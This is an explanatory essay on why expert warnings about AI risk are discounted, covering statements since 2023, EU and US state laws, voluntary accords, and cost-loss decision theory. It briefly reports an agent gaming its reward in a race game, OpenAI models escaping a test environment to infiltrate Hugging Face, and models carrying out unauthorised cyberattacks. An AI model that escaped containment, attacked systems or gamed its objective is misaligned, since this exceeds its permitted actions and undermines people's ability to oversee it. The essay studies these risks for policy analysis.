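# Why expert warnings about AI risk are often ignored, and how overconfident forecasts affect policy

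## The warnings about AI and what governments have done about them

Expert warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements by people with relevant knowledge that the technology could do serious harm and that someone should act to prevent it. A few date from the first years of computing. Most have come since 2023, soon after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT made the abilities of such systems widely known, and their signers include many of the field's best-known researchers and the heads of the companies that build the systems. Governments have responded with some binding laws, mainly in the European Union and a few American states, and otherwise mostly with voluntary arrangements and talks. Whether governments have ignored the warnings depends on what each warning claimed and asked for, and on how reliable AI forecasts are, since both alarmed and sceptical forecasters can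 be more confident than their evidence justifies.

### What the warnings are about

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on which one the forecaster uses. A *superintelligence* would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

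The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, according to the first line of VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A White House document on "super intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence in the older sense.

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the argument that people could lose control of an AI that is neither conscious nor hostile. Developers have to give a system a goal, and they often specify it badly. In one case they trained an agent to collect points in a computer race, expecting it to learn to win, but it went round in circles picking up points instead. Such an error does limited damage in a narrow system. But acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would help a far more capable system achieve almost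 any goal, and people who intervened would be trying to stop something cleverer than themselves. If developers also used such systems to improve AI, that gap in ability could widen fast. Getting a system to pursue what its makers actually want is still an unsolved problem, which researchers call the alignment problem.

### The warnings and their demands

Warnings about AI are as old as the field, though the three early ones described here were not appeals to governments. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good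 argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments". Under its proposal, AI laboratories would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter included the rhetorical question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the early signers, and tens of thousands of people followed. No leading laboratory announced such a pause.

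Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and called reducing it "a global priority". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement did not specify any measures, a deadline or who should act. CNN complained in its media newsletter that most outlets had treated the statement as just another headline, and that some major ones had left it off their homepages.

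A full programme came in May 2024, in a paper in the journal *Science*, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, wrote it with 23 others, among them Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The announcement in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* gives their requests in some detail:

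- Governments should set up expert oversight bodies that can act quickly, with far more money. The US AI Safety Institute then had $10 million a year, against $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.
- Risk assessments should be compulsory and carry enforceable consequences.
- Developers should have to show that their systems cannot cause harm, by means of the "safety cases" already customary in aviation.
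- Strict rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability, and relax if progress slows.

The paper's recommendations went further for exceptionally capable future systems: governments should be prepared to license their development, restrict their autonomy and halt work on them until adequate protections exist.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand than before. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, less predictably, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

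Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report series after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and more than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They reviewed the evidence but made no policy recommendations. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is.

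Company heads and staff grew more insistent over the same year. In January Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a 38-page essay. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it warned of "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and well. In July employees in the industry issued a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

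Two events partly explain the timing. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and a researcher had just quit Anthropic in protest. Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed with Amodei, according to *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in his own essay that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than themselves.

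### Possible, likely, near

All of these documents claim that catastrophe is possible, but they say much less about whether it is likely or near, and what they say on those points differs.

| Warning | How likely? | How near? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No figure | No date, but asks for an immediate pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No figure | No date |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | No figure; "a very real chance" in Oxford's summary | Very powerful systems possible this decade or next |
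| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No figure | Notes that companies aim to build it in the coming decade |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Experts disagree widely | Current systems not yet capable of it |
| Amodei's statements, 2025–2026 | 1 in 4 that things go "really, really badly" | Imminent, in Axios' summary |

The easiest claim to establish is that a harm is possible. This requires a coherent account of how the harm could happen and no known safeguard that rules it out. Brookings' commentary accepts that such harm is possible but argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems.

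A claim about likelihood needs at least a rough probability, and the big collective statements avoid giving one. That helped them gather signatures, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign the 2023 sentence as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. Individuals have been more specific. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI in December 2026 reports Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly", and Russell's view that building superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Russell means the end of human life, whereas Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of that.

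The timing in a warning is the easiest part to misread, because it usually applies to a capability and not to a disaster. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," published in *Science* in 2024, says leaders should take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields in the 2020s or 2030s. This is a weaker claim than a prediction of catastrophe by 2035, because it describes a possibility and concerns only what AI will be able to do.

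A July 2025 Brookings commentary treats the danger as possible but not near. It cites diminishing returns from training ever larger models, and a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also says there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Later developments have weakened this last claim. Amodei has since written, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that models produce most of the code at major AI companies, and by December 2026 the Associated Press was describing models that solve complex multistep problems independently and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Amodei has a commercial interest in such models, and writing code is only part of research. Faster progress also does not settle whether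 the outcome will be catastrophic. Still, a government that set the subject aside in mid-2025 because the technology looked remote would have good reason to revisit that judgement.

The distinction matters because the claims support different measures. The possibility of harm is enough to justify research and monitoring. Its likelihood affects how much is worth giving up to prevent it, and how soon it might happen affects whether slow measures, such as statutes and technical standards, can take effect in time.

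### Binding law in Europe and the American states

The most extensive binding law is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the pause letter, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have started it. But legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, companies that supply these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note in The Legal 500. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals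 list problems of controlling a model among those risks.

The EU then postponed a different part of the Act, the duties on "high-risk" systems, which had been due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and they entered into force on 27 July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

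Critics of the EU can fairly call this a retreat on everyday uses of AI, but the EU did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which come closest to the subject of the warnings. The same amendments gave the EU's AI Office powers of inspection and banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, as the law firm William Fry notes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

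In the United States, the states acted first. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about such risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents promptly. Illinois has also passed legislation. The California and New York laws require companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk but leave them largely free to decide how to handle it.

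Federal officials have tried more than once to block such state laws. A proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes these events and reports the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those totals cover AI bills in general, so they give little indication of how many states have addressed catastrophic risk.

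### Accords, talks and the missing federal law

The federal government's own measures have been voluntary. In August 2026 it introduced a pre-release security review of advanced models, which companies may decline. On 29 September the White House unveiled an executive order and an industry accord. At the unveiling, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord.

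Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal teams and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too. These steps are more definite than the accord was in September, but the companies will still choose their own auditors, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing a date.

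In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the U.S. text refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed establishing the channel among his aims for talks in Shenzhen, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After those talks, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, but VOA notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting. So far, neither country has accepted a limit on the development of frontier AI.

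As of early December 2026, the United States had no binding federal law on the safety of frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, three of the bills that would create one. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also make developers obtain approval before releasing a model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Amodei asked for in September. It was still only a discussion draft, and most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have promised to take the matter up in January.

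### Demands that became law and demands that did not

Governments have acted on some of the warnings much more than others. Parts of the 2024 *Science* programme now have counterparts in law. Europe requires risk assessments for the most powerful models, and both Europe and some American states require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The United States has not adopted the more expensive parts, such as licensing and a regulator funded on the scale of the Food and Drug Administration. No major government has adopted the pause called for in the 2023 letter or the prohibition called for in the 2025 statement. The extinction statement called only for the risk to be made a priority, which a government can do by announcing it in a speech.

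The cost of meeting these demands varies by orders of magnitude. A safety framework takes some of a company's staff time. A regulator of that size would cost billions of dollars a year. A prohibition on superintelligence would require the companies to abandon what Russell calls a $10 trillion mission, and would work only if rival countries also refrained from building it.

The burden a demand would impose does not fully explain whether governments have met it. Congress has not enacted even incident reporting, which would impose little. It is also hard to credit a particular law to a particular warning. The EU began work on its AI Act before the recent wave of statements. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, House members introduced a bill that would let the government order an AI system shut down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch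 Bill* (2026). When legislators have not met a demand, the outcome alone does not show whether they doubted the danger or believed in it but thought the measure too burdensome.

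## What it means to ignore a warning, and when it is a mistake

A government that does not do what a warning's author asked has not necessarily ignored the warning, though people tend to say it has. The minister may never have seen the document, or may have read it carefully and decided that the remedy would be worse than the danger. To judge the government's response, it helps to know what happened to the warning and how likely a harm must be to justify a precaution.

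### Six outcomes for a warning

A warning can fail to produce action in six ways. Several examples come from military intelligence, because governments and historians have examined its failed warnings in great detail.

- The warning never arrives. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, several US agencies held pieces of evidence about its plans, and secrecy rules stopped some of those pieces from travelling any further. Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor* gives this account in summarising the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's book on the attack.
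- The warning arrives, but its readers do not understand it. In the ten days before the attack, US radio analysts heard nothing from Japan's aircraft carriers. They reported "no indications of any movement", perhaps meaning only that they did not know where the carriers were. The Office of Naval Intelligence concluded on 1 December that the carriers were still in home waters. If the analysts did mean that they had no idea, their wording was misleading, according to Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*.
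- The readers understand it but do not believe it. Israel's military command thought war more likely in May 1973 than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. No war came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, reports this on the word of another scholar, and one case cannot settle how far false alarms damage trust in general.
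- The readers believe it but rank it below other matters. The Brookings commentary of 2025 recommends roughly this treatment for the danger of an AI catastrophe.
- The readers rank it high, but someone else blocks the measure. California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047, for example, only for Governor Newsom to veto it.
- The readers weigh it and reject it. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a memorandum against deeper American involvement in Vietnam. President Johnson considered Ball's case and escalated the war anyway. A magazine printed the memorandum in 1972 as "The Prophecy the President Rejected".

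To ignore a warning is to receive it, be able to understand it and give it no real consideration. People cannot ignore a warning that never reached them, although an official who failed to pass it on may have ignored it. A reader who disbelieves a warning ignores it if they dismiss it without looking at the evidence or the warner's record. Giving a warning low priority counts as ignoring it if nobody ever compared the danger with the matters that took precedence. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, described this kind of neglect in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book. The passage, reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), lists procrastination, decisions that drag on because officials disagree, and contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. By this definition, Johnson did not ignore Ball, even though events proved Ball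 right.

Whether a warning was ignored can also depend on whose actions we consider. The legislators who voted for SB 1047 acted on a warning, and the governor vetoed the bill after reviewing it. *Discounting* is a more neutral term than ignoring, and it means giving a warning less weight than its author asks for, with or without good reason.

Few of the AI warnings since 2023 were ignored because they never reached governments. The warnings were public, the press covered them, and governments themselves commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The other five outcomes are all possible, and each calls for a different remedy. Clearer writing can help when readers misunderstand a warning, for instance, but it won't stop a governor from vetoing a bill that acts on one.

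### The action threshold

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when to act on a forecast, and it carries over to other kinds of warning. It goes back at least to work by Ångström in 1922, according to *Predictability and economic value*. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, derive it for someone who has organised an event for Saturday and is worried about the weather. Cancelling in advance costs C, whatever the weather turns out to be. Going ahead costs nothing if the weather is good and a larger sum, L, if it is bad. If bad weather has probability p, going ahead costs pL on average. Cancelling is therefore the better choice when C is less than pL, or in other words when

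p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost. For example, if a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1 (Palmer and Richardson, *Decisions, decisions…!*).

The rule holds only if the precaution would prevent the whole loss L, and it may prevent much less. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, its expected benefit is epL and the threshold rises to C/(eL). With C at 1 and L at 50, the threshold is 2% for a perfect precaution, 4% for one that prevents half the loss and 20% for one that prevents a tenth of it. A precaution that prevents less than 2% of the loss is not worth taking even if the harm is certain.

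Much of the disagreement about AI policy is over how far a policy would reduce the risk. Two people can agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about a moratorium in one country, because one of them expects developers elsewhere to continue.

C also varies between the measures that experts propose in a single warning. A small probability of harm can justify incident reporting, if reporting helps at all, while a prohibition on superintelligence needs a much stronger case. A government could accept everything the experts say about the danger, adopt incident reporting, and refuse the prohibition without making a mistake.

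### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe AI. A precaution costs 1 and would fully prevent a loss of 50, so the threshold for taking it is a 2% probability of danger. Before any warning, the probability is 1%. This is called the prior, and it is too low to justify the precaution.

How much an expert's warning should influence the government depends on how often that expert warns when there is danger and how often when there is none. Suppose that out of 10,000 similar cases, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe, and that a selective expert warns in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. The expert then gives 80 warnings in dangerous cases and 990 in safe ones. The chance of danger after a warning is therefore 80 in 1,070, or about 7.5%, which is high enough that the government should act.

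A jumpy expert also warns in 80% of dangerous cases, but in 40% of safe ones too. This expert warns in 80 dangerous cases and 3,960 safe ones, so the probability of danger after a warning is just under 2%, which is slightly too low for the government to act.

| What the government has heard | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | Probability of danger | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | No |
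| The selective expert's warning | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | Yes |
| One jumpy expert's warning | 80 | 3,960 | 1.98% | No |
| Independent warnings from two jumpy experts | 64 | 1,584 | 3.9% | Yes |
| One jumpy expert's warning and a repetition of it | 80 | 3,960 | 1.98% | No |

A *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. The government should act on every warning from the selective expert, even though more than nine in ten are false alarms, because doing so costs 1,070 and prevents losses of 4,000. Acting on every warning from the jumpy expert would cost 4,040 and prevent the same losses.

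Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition. Let H be the share of dangerous cases in which the expert warns, F the share of safe cases in which the expert warns, and s the prior. Acting on the warnings is cheaper on average than never acting if

H/F > C/(L − C) × (1 − s)/s

With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is about 2.02. The selective expert's ratio of 8 is well above that, while the jumpy expert's ratio of 2 is just below it. An expert's hit rate is therefore of little use unless we also know how often the same expert warns about things that turn out to be safe. Nobody can measure either rate for AI catastrophe, because none has occurred, and people disagree about whether anyone can defend a value for p.

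### How much agreement among experts adds

Independent warnings from two jumpy experts raise the probability to about 3.9%, well over the threshold, although neither warning would have been enough alone. If the second expert only repeats the first, the second warning does not change the probability. Real cases usually lie between these two. If the second expert copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability is about 2.5%.

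The gap widens quickly as more experts join the warning. Ten jumpy experts who warned independently would raise the probability from 1% to about 91%, but if nine of them were repeating the tenth, it would rise only to just under 2%. An open letter would carry ten signatures in either case, so readers can learn very little from the count alone. They also need to know how far the signatories reached their judgements separately. Experts can agree because each of them has examined the danger, but also because they trained in the same laboratories, read the same papers and find the same few people persuasive.

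In their work on intelligence, Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on each other as one source. In their study of Pearl Harbor, they count the Navy's two listening stations separately because the stations intercepted radio traffic independently. Warnings about AI are harder to separate. Yoshua Bengio was involved in the pause letter, the *Science* paper, the superintelligence statement and the International AI Safety Report, so counting these as four independent warnings counts his judgement four times. A later warning from the same person still adds information if it rests on new evidence, and the more recent documents can draw on evidence from systems that did not exist in March 2023.

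An open letter also lists who signed but not who read it and declined. In the invented example, an expert who looks at a case and stays silent is evidence of safety. If two jumpy experts warn and a third stays silent, all independently, the probability falls back to about 1.3%, below the threshold. Surveys of a whole field avoid this problem better than letters, as long as enough of the field replies.

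### Acting on an improbable danger

Officials sometimes stop discussing a warning once they decide that the event probably won't happen. Betts repeats a story about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. The man said that the "worriers and fretters" came to him every year with predictions of war, that he denied it each time, and that he was "only wrong twice." He was almost always right, but he failed to predict either world war.

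Blum and Paté-Cornell quantify this for Pearl Harbor. They model a US Navy analyst who, every twelve hours from 27 November 1941, revises the probability that Japan's carriers are heading for each of six targets and then decides whether to raise an alert or wait. The analyst's only new evidence is that the carriers' radios are still silent. At the start, Manila Bay is the most likely target at 85.5%, compared with 9.5% for Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is. As late as 6 December, the model gives only a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within the next seven days, yet it recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was even lower.

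The recommendation depends on how the losses compare. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an Oahu alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise attack there, and they assume that the fleet needs two days' notice. They found no document in which American commanders made this comparison, and they admit that the figures rest only on their own sense of history. They also built the model knowing which target Japan had chosen. The case still illustrates how a target with a small chance of being hit can deserve more attention than the most likely one, but it cannot establish that the Navy should have raised the alarm on 2 December.

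### Right to discount, and still wrong

The government was right, by a narrow margin, not to act on the jumpy expert's warning. In about one such case in fifty, though, the danger is real and the loss follows. It then seems obvious in hindsight that the government ignored a good warning, even though it decided correctly on the evidence it had.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once you know it. Wohlstetter made the point about Pearl Harbor by distinguishing *signals* from *noise*. Signals are evidence of the coming event, and noise is everything else that arrives with them, much of it accurate information about other dangers. In 1941 a good deal of evidence pointed towards a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, as Stanford University Press notes, and the signals of an attack on Hawaii got lost in it. A US Army analysis that July listed five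 places Japan might try to seize, and Hawaii was not one of them. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations", by which he meant an obsession with a few dangers that were familiar but not necessarily likely.

The 9/11 Commission went back to Wohlstetter for the same reason. Its *Foresight—and Hindsight* opens by quoting her observation that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". According to passages it reproduces, American intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States in July 1995 and named the places most at risk: the White House, the Capitol, symbols of capitalism such as Wall Street, power grids and other infrastructure, places where crowds gather, such as sports arenas, and civil aviation. Civil aviation stands out to a reader today because of the 2001 attacks, but in 1995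 it was one entry on a list that covered much of the country's public life, and a government could not have guarded everything on it equally.

Collections of warnings that came true, such as the past cases in Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's *Warnings*, are especially prone to this bias because they leave out the warnings that sounded just as urgent but came to nothing.

Hindsight can also make a useful warning look foolish. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost surprise, the prediction will seem wrong. Betts takes this paradox from the historian Avi Shlaim. So the absence of harm does not prove that a warning was a false alarm, since one also has to know what would have happened without the precaution. A *miss*, a harm that happens without a warning or after a warning that nobody acted on, is much easier to see.

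This does not excuse every government that was caught unprepared, but it does mean that critics need to establish what probability the evidence supported at the time, what the precaution would have cost and how well it would have worked. Minutes, memoranda and published reasons from before the event are good evidence on all three points, while the event itself is weak evidence.

### Objections to the rule

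One problem with the threshold C/L is that it approaches zero as L grows, so anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe seems able to justify any precaution, however unlikely the catastrophe is. If extinction counts as an unlimited loss, following the rule means spending almost everything to guard against each scenario in which it could happen.

Stephenson's condition gives a partial answer. The rarer an event is, the better the warner has to be. If the prior in the worked example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, an expert would need to warn about 204 times as often in dangerous cases as in safe ones before acting on the warnings was worthwhile. Nobody could demonstrate such a record for something that has never happened. But if the loss were also a hundred times larger, the required ratio would drop back to about 2. Stephenson assumes that losses have an upper limit, as weather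 damage does, and people who worry about extinction dispute that assumption.

A more practical answer is that money and political attention are limited. A government facing ten improbable catastrophes cannot spend everything on each, so it has to compare how well the evidence supports each probability and how much a precaution would help. The objection is also strongest against people whose case rests on a tiny probability. Dario Amodei's estimate of one in four is not tiny, and the dispute with him is about whether to believe it.

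Stephenson also found that how many false alarms a government should accept depends on what it is trying to minimise. In his example, the hazard occurs on one day in thirty and the precaution costs a tenth of the loss. A government that wants the lowest average cost should accept false alarms on about 8% of safe days, while one that mainly wants to avoid a ruinous total should accept them on about 23%. A country that gets only one chance with a technology has good reason to care more about ruin than about averages. It also has reason to be wary of a formula that forecasters developed for recurring events.

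Precautions carry risks of their own, which should be included in C. Admirals knew that sending the Pacific Fleet to sea would interrupt its training for a war they expected anyway. Critics of an AI pause argue that it would delay medical benefits or let less careful developers take the lead. If the precaution in the worked example had a 1% chance of causing a separate loss of 50, C would rise to 1.5 and the threshold would rise from 2% to 3%. The selective expert's warning would still justify the precaution. But if the side effects could be as bad as the original danger, the size of the catastrophe would no longer favour acting, because both acting and not acting would risk a loss of that size.

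### Whether to wait

A government can also put the decision off in the hope of learning more. Jewson and colleagues extend the cost-loss rule to cover this. Their organiser can cancel on Thursday at a low price, or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel then. The organiser should cancel on Thursday if

cost now < q × cost later + (1 − q) × m × L

where q is the chance that Friday's forecast will lead to cancellation, and m is the chance of bad weather if it does not. When they tested the method on artificial temperature forecasts, it led to better decisions on average than three simpler strategies.

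The invented example illustrates when waiting can be better than acting now. Suppose one jumpy expert has warned, a second will report independently next month, and the precaution costs 1 now but will cost 1.2 by then. There is a 41% chance that the second expert will warn and the government will act. If the second expert stays silent, a danger of about 0.7% remains. The expected cost of waiting is about 0.69, compared with 1 for acting now and 0.99 for never acting, so the government should wait.

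If the selective expert has warned, the government should act at once. Even if a jumpy second expert then stayed silent, the probability would still be about 2.6%, above the 2.4% threshold for acting next month. The government would take the precaution whether or not the second expert warned, and would only pay more for it by waiting. Delaying for more research makes sense when some possible result would change the decision.

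These sums assume that the harm cannot happen during the wait and that the precaution will still be available afterwards. If a technology may spread too widely to control, a government that waits may lose its chance to act. Acting early can also close off options, for example if a law locks in technical rules that soon prove wrong. Choosing well also depends on knowing how much better the later forecast is likely to be. The organiser can estimate this from past forecasts, but a government has no comparable record for judging how much next year's AI research will settle. Schelling noticed that people tend to wait until they are certain it is time to act, and that by then it is usually too late.

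Some policies avoid an all-or-nothing choice. Jewson and colleagues mention a flood defence that a local government could build now and strengthen later, probably at a higher total cost. The automatic rules proposed in the 2024 *Science* paper are similar. Legislators would debate them early and impose most of the burden only if the danger became more imminent.

### Why some failures will remain

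The threshold works only if somebody receives the warning, understands it and makes the comparison. Betts, a political scientist who had served briefly on the staff of the US National Security Council, doubted that any reorganisation could guarantee this. His 1978 article gives three reasons: evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms that follow one failure fade before the next. He blames the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who miss the relevant facts. Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence* quotes his conclusion that the crucial mistakes are made "most often by the decision makers who consume the product" of the intelligence services.

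Betts's strongest evidence is that a remedy for one intelligence failure can cause another. In 1973, officials overlooked signs of war because the signs contradicted finished assessments that played down the danger. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, American decision-makers instead paid too much attention to the latest raw reports. A rule to trust raw reports would have helped in 1973 and done harm in 1974. Betts finds that other remedies, such as worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. He adds that even as a junior member of the council's staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

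Copying another country's institutions would not solve the problem either. Betts lists six reforms proposed for Israel after the 1973 war and shows that the United States, which had also failed to foresee the war, already had or had once had a counterpart to each. In a later book he made a similar argument about the "fusion" centres that a presidential commission recommended in 2005 to bring together analysts from different agencies. According to the CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of that book, he pointed out that such centres reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to information. The reviewer agreed with him that a "zero defects" standard is unrealistic and hinders useful reform.

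Betts did not argue that every failure was unavoidable, and leaders who dismiss a sound estimate are still to blame even if others have done the same. He also draws mostly on studies of surprise attacks, in which an enemy hides its plans, whereas AI companies announce many of theirs. But he observed that leaders who are not experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree, and this applies directly to governments that take advice on AI. If the advisers have equal skill and standing, a fair hearing helps the wrong case as much as the right one.

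## Past warnings about technology that were ignored, heeded or wrong

Leaders who cannot judge between disagreeing experts might hope to learn from history what true warnings have in common. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked for the US National Security Council, looked for these common features in *Warnings* (2017), but every past warning they examined had turned out to be right.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

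Clarke told Big Think that the idea came from official inquiries, which after almost every disaster found an expert who had predicted it from data but whom other experts had not believed. He and Eddy call such people Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. The first half of the book covers seven of them, including people who warned about Hurricane Katrina, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the rise of Islamic State. The second half covers people with warnings about the future, from asteroids to AI.

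To decide which current warnings deserve attention, Clarke and Eddy devised a "Cassandra coefficient", a checklist of 24 factors in four groups:

- The warning itself. People find it hard to accept a danger that is very large or that has never occurred.
- The decision-makers. They may lack the expertise to follow the data, have too many other problems, or each assume that somebody else is responsible.
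- The person warning. A Cassandra is a proven expert who works from data, often with an off-putting personality.
- The critics. They may have a professional or financial stake in the warning being wrong.

An analyst scores these factors by judgement. Garber (2017) notes in a review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, that the book does not offer a formula.

The factor most relevant to AI is *initial occurrence syndrome*, the tendency to dismiss a predicted event because nothing like it has happened before. Clarke's example is Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, who predicted that a terrorist group would seize a large territory and govern cities of more than a million people. No terrorist group had ever done that, and officials in Washington thought he was exaggerating. Allied governments with their own Middle East experts did not predict it either.

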